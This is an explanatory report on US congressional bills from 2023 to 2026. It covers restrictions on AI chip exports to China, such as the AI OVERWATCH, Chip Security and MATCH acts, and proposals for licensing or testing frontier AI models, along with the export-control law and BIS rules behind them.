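# Chip-Export Bills and Frontier AI Oversight Bills in the US Congress, 2023–2026

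## What does existing law cover, and how does Congress change it?

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced two kinds of bill on advanced artificial intelligence. Export bills would restrict or monitor sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to foreign buyers, especially those in China. Domestic oversight bills would impose requirements such as licensing, testing, audits or incident reports on the American companies that build the most capable AI models. At the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted no binding oversight of those companies. Chip restrictions were closer to enactment, with both the Republican Speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader supporting their addition to the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

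A 2018 statute already gives the executive branch wide power over chip exports, and successive administrations have used it both to tighten and to loosen restrictions. Congress has passed no comparable statute on building AI models.

### Models, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in law, so bills usually identify these models by the developer's revenue, by training compute, or by both. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Rules and bills repeatedly set 10^26 operations as the threshold above which legal duties begin.

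A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 29,000 H100s, data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia, for 100 days. This assumes that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and that developers get 40% of that in practice. Companies also need chips to run a model for its users after training. A government can count chips and stop them at a border, which it cannot easily do with algorithms or expertise. Export bills therefore target the chips, while oversight bills often use the amount of computing to decide which developers must comply.

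An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export-control rules, and officials there and in other departments judge the application against a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they nearly always refuse. Some lawyers describe that policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each sale on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

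### What the 2018 statute allows

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the source of this power. Under its central provision, the president "shall control" exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether the people moving them are American or foreign. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. The Secretary of Commerce keeps the control list, requires licences, attaches conditions to them, and can suspend or revoke them. The Secretary can also take any other action necessary to carry out the act, so long as no law prohibits it.

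US export jurisdiction covers American-made goods and foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal share of American content. BIS has extended it to some chips that foreign factories produce with American technology or equipment. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence to be shipped between two Asian countries.

ECRA's statement of policy allows export controls only to the extent that national security or foreign policy requires, and only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy. Another provision forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. The procedural limits are much lighter. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and wait before the rule takes effect, but ECRA exempts BIS from those steps, so a chip rule can take effect on the day it is published.

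### The chip rules since 2022

In October 2022, BIS added certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and chipmaking equipment to its control list. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, cutting the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

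The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rules in October 2023, with the stated aim of restricting technology that China could use "to modernize its military capabilities" (BIS, 2023). BIS now looked at a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which combines its speed with the bit length of its operations, and at how densely that performance is packed. This change brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS also began to require licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia's next product for the Chinese market was the H20, a reduced version of the H100.

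In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it. The Trump administration also required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then approved sales that summer on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

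The larger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. BIS put the policy into legal form on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

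- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already be on sale in the United States.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips over a network.

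The change applied only to exports from the United States; re-exports from third countries still faced a presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The payment rests on a different law, a trade statute that Trump used to impose a 25% import tariff on these chips. The tariff is to be collected when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing, before they go on to China. Its legality is debatable. The Congressional Research Service explained that a court could treat it as a licence fee, which ECRA forbids, or as a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. Defenders can reply that it is a charge on imports and might also apply to some chips for domestic use. The courts may never hear a test case, because chip sellers have little reason to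 sue when winning could lead to the loss of their licences, and it is unclear who else would have standing. In practice, Congress's response may settle the matter.

The licences that followed covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent, Lau and colleagues reported, citing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

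These rules all covered where chips were sent. They were less clear about whether a Chinese company could use a chip outside China over a network, which is known as remote access. Companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, and data centres grew in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to meet the demand, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

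The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds at once while the agency still takes comments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. BIS also began to require licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

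"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a 10^26-operation training run, so the limit covers clusters far smaller than those used to train frontier models.

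It is unsettled whether ECRA reaches this far. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Congress has not enacted that bill. BIS now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" and treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a licence. The statute's text gives that reading some support, since ECRA covers in-country transfers, but the reading is harder to apply when the chips and their operator stay in place and only the customer changes.

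This record gives supporters of export bills two reasons to legislate. Congress could give BIS explicit authority where current law leaves it in doubt, as with remote access. It could also write limits into law so that a later administration could not remove them by rule, as the administration did with limits on the H200.

### No equivalent for AI models

ECRA governs exports, and an American company that trains a model in an American data centre and offers it to American customers generally exports nothing. The statute does cover some conduct inside the country, such as releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals, and it requires Americans to have a licence to support certain foreign weapons programmes. Neither provision gives the government a general power to decide who may train a model or put one on the market.

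BIS came closest to controlling models themselves in the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a licence requirement for exporting model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its weights were not public. The requirement would have governed only the export of finished models. The November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers of models above a similar threshold to report safety tests, but it gave no agency the power to withhold permission.

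General laws on fraud, consumer protection and liability apply to AI companies, mostly after harm has occurred. To require a licence or an audit before a model's release, Congress would have to define which models the rule covers, choose an agency to enforce it, and set the agency's powers and the penalties. Existing law already provides most of these elements for chip exports.

### From bill to law

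A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. The chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject, called the committee of jurisdiction, and sometimes to several. The chair decides whether the committee will hold hearings and a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. Even a bill that the committee approves may not get a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule.

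In the House, a determined majority can usually pass what it wants. The Rules Committee proposes terms of debate for a contested bill, and a simple majority adopts them and then passes the bill. For bills with wide support, leaders often use a faster procedure called "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires the support of two thirds of those voting.

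Bills move more slowly in the Senate, where senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely unless three fifths of the full chamber, normally 60 senators, vote to end it. Final passage takes only a simple majority, but a contested bill seldom reaches that vote without 60 senators agreeing to end debate. Neither party has 60 seats, and neither will in the Congress that opens in January 2027, when Democrats will hold the 56-to-44 majority they won in the November 2026 elections. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote requirement, but senators can strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so it is poorly suited to an export ban or a testing requirement.

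Senators can also skip the whole sequence by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill, and if nobody objects, it passes within minutes without a recorded vote. If even one senator objects, the bill's supporters must persuade the majority leader to give it several days of floor time. A leader with nominations and spending bills waiting may refuse, even when a large majority favours the bill.

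Both chambers must pass identical text. If their versions differ, one chamber can accept the other's, the two can trade amendments, or negotiators can write a compromise for both to approve. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The possibility of a veto is especially important for export bills, because many of them would take away discretion that the president now holds under ECRA.

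Sponsors who doubt that a bill can pass alone try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that leaders feel bound to finish every year, such as government funding or the defence policy bill. The attached text then needs no separate floor vote, and opponents must defeat the larger bill or persuade its negotiators to drop the provision. ECRA became law in August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. Funding bills can also affect how firmly BIS applies its rules. The package that both chambers passed in January 2026 included at least $10 million for enforcing the restrictions on advanced chips, according to Mondaq (2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that it has not passed by then.

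## What would the chip-export bills do?

Chinese companies can get advanced computing power by buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them in other countries, or making their own. Six export bills in the present Congress would close or narrow these four routes. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put three of the bills (the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act) into the final defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, and its wording may differ from the April and June 2026 versions of OVERWATCH and Chip Security, which detail the duties those two bills would impose.

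| Bill | Trigger | Requirement | What officials could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | An application to export advanced chips to a country of concern | The exporter certifies that American buyers come first | Whether to approve a certified sale |
| SAFE Chips Act | An application to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea a chip above the limits of late 2025 | BIS refuses for 30 months | Whether to loosen the limits afterwards |
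| AI OVERWATCH Act | An application to send data-centre chips to a country of concern, or to a company based there | BIS refuses the strongest chips; for weaker ones it sends Congress certifications and waits 30 days | Whether to approve weaker chips and, later, where to draw the line |
| Chip Security Act | Export of an AI data-centre chip to any foreign country | Someone can verify that the chip has not gone astray | Which method to require, and whether to grant a waiver |
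| Remote Access Security Act | Use of a controlled chip over a network by a foreign party | Nothing automatic; BIS gains the power to require licences | Whether and how to use the power |
| MATCH Act | The end of a period of talks with allies | The administration applies American controls to foreign toolmakers | How to negotiate, and what servicing to permit |

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would give American companies first claim on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted it for inclusion in the 2025 defence bill and also introduced it separately as the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025). His five co-sponsors included the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer.

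A company that wanted a licence to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern would have to certify several facts about its own order book. The September 2025 text in the Congressional Record (2025) lists them:

- American customers who asked for the chip had priority over the foreign buyer.
- The exporter has no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one.
- It cannot foresee that the sale will create such a backlog or reduce production capacity for American customers.
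- It does not offer foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS would have to deny any application without the certification. It could still refuse an application that had one.

The strength of this rule would depend on American demand. While American cloud companies are waiting for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia could not honestly certify a sale of those chips, or comparable ones, to China. If supply caught up, or if no American customer wanted a weaker chip such as the H20, Nvidia could easily certify the sale. The bill would protect American customers' priority and limit China's computing power only as a side effect. It also relies on the exporter's forecast of its own production, which BIS would find hard to check.

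Banks says the January 2026 rule on H200 exports adopted the bill's core principles, according to a release carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The claim is partly fair, since the rule forbids exports that delay American orders, but BIS could drop that condition by issuing another rule.

### Measuring a chip

SAFE Chips and OVERWATCH would limit how powerful a chip China may buy, whatever the state of American demand. OVERWATCH does this with the measures that BIS already uses, chiefly total processing performance (TPP). The export rules define it as:

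TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. Each step contains two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. Manufacturers' speed figures already count both operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the numbers. A chip usually runs about twice as fast when the bit length halves, so the product stays much the same. If it differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Manufacturers also advertise a higher speed for data in which many values are zero, but that figure isn't used to calculate TPP.

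Commonly published specifications for three Nvidia chips, all at 16 bits, give these results:

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- B200, a chip of the Blackwell generation: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. That area is about 814 square millimetres for both the H20 and the H200, and roughly 1,600 for the B200.

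| | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 36,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | about 22.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| January 2026 rule | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
| OVERWATCH tier | Covered: licence possible | Covered: licence possible | Restricted: no licence |

The H20 and H200 fall below the January rule's limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, and the B200 exceeds both. OVERWATCH uses the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 for its upper tier, so it divides these three chips the same way the rule does. The bill and the rule differ in how much discretion they give officials over chips above and below that limit.

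### The two tiers of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the original bill, *H.R. 6875* (2025). A January 2026 amendment added a two-year ban on sales of the strongest chips, and Democrats on the committee then backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Banks introduced a Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in April. In June, Mast filed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

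Both 2026 texts cover sales to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is there. They would therefore cover sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State may add others already under a US arms embargo. The bills exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips.

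The lower tier, "covered" chips, begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at lower values for chips with high performance density. It also includes any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more. The bandwidth threshold brings in the H20, which falls just below the processing limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a performance density of 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a language model must keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, so a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can still serve users well.

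The upper tier, "restricted" chips, begins at a TPP of 21,000, or at a density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the restricted tier begins much lower, at the same processing limits as the covered tier. BIS could therefore license the H200 but not a new chip with a TPP of 5,000, which is less than a third of the H200's. This rule would stop Nvidia from designing another H800 just under the latest limits. But the lower limits for new chips do not count memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could still seek a licence for a successor to the H20 with the same processing power and faster memory.

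For each covered chip sale that it meant to approve, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence, including the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It would also have to certify that:

- the licence contains enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern;
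- the sale will not harm the American defence industry or reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- the sale will not harm the American lead over that country in total installed computing power;
- the sale will not harm national security.

BIS could not use a general licence, which would approve a whole class of sales at once.

Some of these certifications would be very hard to make if taken literally, because any sale adds to China's installed computing power and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services. An administration that wanted to sell could still argue that a given shipment was too small to affect the American lead. ECRA shields most BIS decisions from court review, so Congress would have to answer an implausible certification with publicity or new legislation.

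Banks's summary of the version in the Senate's defence bill describes certifications closer to the January rule. Exports must not undermine American supply, take up manufacturing capacity, break existing limits on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties to gain remote access. These conditions are narrower and easier to check than those on the April list, so BIS would find it easier to approve a sale if they replaced that list.

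The April and June texts would also cancel every existing licence to export covered chips to these buyers, including any granted under the January rule. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day. This freeze would last until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which must assess, among other things, whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips. The texts set no deadline for the strategy, so the Secretary could prolong the freeze by delaying the document or end it sooner by sending the document quickly.

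OVERWATCH would loosen one set of controls. American companies that BIS designates as "trusted" could send covered chips without the usual licence to data centres they own and control in most other countries. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, know its customers, undergo annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half its computing power in the United States.

### Review on the model of arms sales

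In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said the bill would give Congress oversight of chip sales "just as it does with arms sales". Under arms-export law, the president notifies Congress of a large sale and waits, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop it. The House text copies this arrangement by barring BIS from issuing the licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days. The Senate text keeps the certification and the 30-day wait but has no provision for a resolution.

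This difference matters less than it seems, because the president can veto a joint resolution like any other bill, and Congress could pass one without OVERWATCH. In 2019, Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The House text's review provision also has no fast-track procedure to force a vote within the 30 days. In practice, the provision would delay shipments and tell members beforehand who was buying and how many chips, which the Senate version would also do.

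Darrell Issa, a California Republican, wanted Congress's review moved to the start of the application process so that it would not hold up production, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. An earlier review would spare chipmakers some uncertainty, but Congress would be judging a sale before BIS had settled its conditions.

### How long would the Blackwell ban last?

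In the April and June texts, the ban on restricted chips has no end date, though accounts of the bill differ on whether it would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips for a fixed period or permanently. From 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress, BIS could redefine the restricted tier by publishing a notice that changes its technical limits. The change must not harm national security, a majority of the interagency committee on export licences must approve it, and the Commerce Secretary must consult Congress and update the strategy at least 30 days beforehand.

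BIS could therefore raise the limits above the B200's figures after two years and start licensing that chip, while the ban continued for stronger ones. This is why Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, could say that the bill stopped Blackwell sales for at least two years, though its text had no expiry date.

In July, the sponsors shortened the period from two years to 18 months in the Senate's defence-bill version, according to a press report republished as the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) said in a release that the bill extends the existing prohibition "for 18 months". In December, Eastland described a ban of "at least 18 months" in the measure that leaders had cleared.

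The 18 months is most likely the time before BIS may move the line. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, the bill had an 18-month wait like this when it was introduced in December 2025, so the July change would have restored it. "At least" also fits a ban that continues until BIS acts. Banks's wording could equally describe a ban that expires by itself, and only the final text will settle which it is. Either way, Congress would guarantee the ban for about 18 months, and after that Blackwell sales would depend largely on the administration. "Permanent" accurately describes only the form of the ban in the April and June texts.

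The SAFE Chips Act is simpler. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in December 2025. For 30 months, BIS would have to refuse licences to buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for any chip more powerful than those it allowed them when the bill was introduced. After that, the Commerce Department would have to brief Congress a month before loosening the limits. The senators introduced the bill days before Trump announced the H200 policy, so it would have blocked H200 sales to China. OVERWATCH would stop blocking those sales once the strategy was complete and BIS had made its certifications. Meeks, who had introduced a separate House bill to ban H200 sales outright, accepted OVERWATCH as a compromise but said he wished it included the ban.

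### Tracking chips after they leave

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling, in which a buyer in a permitted country passes chips on to China. Limits on licensed sales do not prevent this. The bill's sponsors have softened it considerably since 2025.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the original Chip Security Act. The May 2025 text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip product. The House version, published by the House China Select Committee, limited this requirement to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a chip had gone to the wrong place or been tampered with, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

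By July 2025, the drafters also accepted ways of accounting for chips other than location checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits and certifications by American companies. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year but kept the duty to notify.

The fullest later version is the one that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed for the defence bill in June 2026, also titled House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Commerce would report to Congress on possible methods within 210 days of enactment, propose a rule within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. The rule would apply to covered chips exported to any foreign country, allies included, and Commerce could vary the method by region and by company. Three methods would count, besides others that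 the text allows:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- checks of a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server.

Commerce "may", but no longer must, include a duty to report suspected diversion in the rule. It could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require the information needed to maintain it. Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

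The text also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", which would disable a chip remotely, or a location system that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not prohibit Commerce from requiring these features, and it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. In a later phase, Commerce would study stronger protections against tampering and could require them.

### Are location checks feasible?

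The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chip companies, calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in a former congressman's opinion column in Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who backs the bill, says the technical tools already exist, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

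To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. The method needs no satellite receiver, and slowing the reply only makes the chip appear farther away. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a design of this kind in 2024.

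If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the test is easy to pass even with some delay from ordinary internet traffic. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, leaving little time for delays from indirect routes and busy equipment. The checks would therefore work well in Malaysia or the Gulf states and less well near the Chinese border, where Commerce might prefer audits.

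Smugglers could get around the check in two main ways. The first is to disconnect the chip from the internet so that the server gets no answer. A missing answer does not prove smuggling, since operators also switch chips off and send them for repair, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit. The second is to extract the secret key and put it in another device near the server. This would defeat the check completely, and how hard it is depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

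Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for government audits, Eastland reported. A company would be unlikely to impose a tool on its own customers if it thought the tool could not work, so the announcement is good evidence that tracking is practical among operators that agree to run the software. But a smuggler would try to remove the software or feed it false data, and the announcement does not refute the claim that the mechanisms are untested against people who want to defeat them.

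The association's word "infeasible" also fits the May 2025 version of the bill better than the June 2026 version. The earlier version required location verification within six months. Under the later one, a company could comply through audits and attestations even if no location check proved reliable, and Commerce could require only techniques that are already feasible.

Security is a more serious concern than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate or disable chips in sensitive American systems, because the same chips are sold in the United States. The June text partly meets this objection. It exempts chips in the United States and does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security.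 But if Nvidia shipped the same software on every chip, a flaw would still affect the exempt ones. Audits don't carry this risk, but they take more labour and find a missing chip only at the next inspection.

### Renting chips abroad

A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were training a model on it over the internet. The April and June versions of OVERWATCH would not have stopped this either, because their licence requirement depends on who receives the chip. They would cover a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, but not one that a Malaysian company owned and rented to Chinese customers.

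The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by adding remote access to the activities the executive branch can control under ECRA. BIS would decide which users, chips and purposes need a licence, much as it does for physical exports, and the bill itself would not prohibit any rental. Of the six bills, it would leave the executive branch the most discretion, because it would add to the government's powers without telling officials how to use them.

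BIS issued its November 2026 rule without the act. The rule rests on an unsettled reading of ECRA, and a later administration could withdraw it. Eastland reported that the version of OVERWATCH in the defence bill contains its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms, with the backing of Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. If these provisions become law, Congress will have endorsed controls on remote use in a statute for the first time. Whether they also protect the November rule from legal challenge will depend on whether they let BIS license remote access itself or only make limits on it a condition of approving a sale.

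### Chipmaking tools

Chinese companies that cannot buy, smuggle or rent American chips can turn to domestic ones, which China's factories make partly with foreign equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other essential tools. If only American toolmakers face strict controls, Chinese factories can buy from those toolmakers' foreign competitors.

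The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with key allies for a set period, after which the administration would have to apply American controls to foreign companies' sales. BIS already claims authority over some foreign-made goods, so the main change is that the administration would have to use such authority. American negotiators could tell the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls were coming in any case and that they would do better to write their own. The administration would still control the talks but could no longer let them drag on without result. One drawback is that foreign toolmakers would have a reason to replace American parts.

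The sponsors have softened the rules on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so without servicing the factories would gradually produce less. Earlier wording would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Under the version cleared for the defence bill, they would need American permission, so the administration could let some factories keep running and others deteriorate.

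## What did the licensing and compute-threshold proposals of 2023–2025 require?

Between September 2023 and September 2025, a few senators from both parties proposed that the government examine the most capable AI models before American companies release them. They wrote two outlines, which they called frameworks, and two bills. The proposed limits on who may release a model grew weaker over time. Both frameworks called for licences. The 2024 bill replaced the licence with a review that could end in a ban, and the 2025 bill only required developers to take part in government testing.

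| | Hawley–Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | Romney framework, April 2024 | Romney bill, December 2024 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for certain dangerous fields | Much the same, if people in the United States can use them | All models above 10^26 operations |
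| Risks | Privacy, civil rights, consumer harm and others | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, civil liberties, jobs and others |
| Step before release | The company holds a licence | The model gets a licence | The developer tests the model and notifies the government | The developer takes part in Energy Department testing |
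| Could officials stop a dangerous model? | Not specified | Yes, by refusing a licence | Yes, after a review | No, if the developer has taken part |
| Penalty | Not specified | Not specified | Up to $1 million a day, or up to ten years in prison for defying a ban | At least $1 million a day |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced their framework on 8 September 2023. They led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the subcommittee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models.

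The proposal from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. It would also monitor AI's effects on the economy, including employment.

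The framework made four other recommendations:

- People could sue AI companies whose systems breach their privacy, violate their civil rights or cause other recognised harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.
- The government would use export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations.
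- Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. A public database would record serious incidents.
- Consumers would get notice when an AI system makes a decision against them, along with a right to human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The senators' proposal leaves the hardest parts of a licensing law open. They gave examples of sophisticated models but no test for identifying one, and they did not say on what grounds the body could refuse a licence. The body would also have supervised many companies with no connection to frontier models, because facial-recognition systems can be small and cheap. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Oversight of AI* that the right to sue could bring a wave of lawsuits.

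Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No comprehensive bill followed, and members of Congress took up the recommendations separately.

The framework's call for export controls has advanced furthest, and three export bills are now cleared for the defence bill. They cover chips and chipmaking tools, while the framework would also have restricted transfers of models. Child protection has advanced too. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using AI companion chatbots (Newsmax, *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The framework had also asked Congress to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, and Congress did much of that in May 2025 with the Take It Down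 Act, which other members sponsored.

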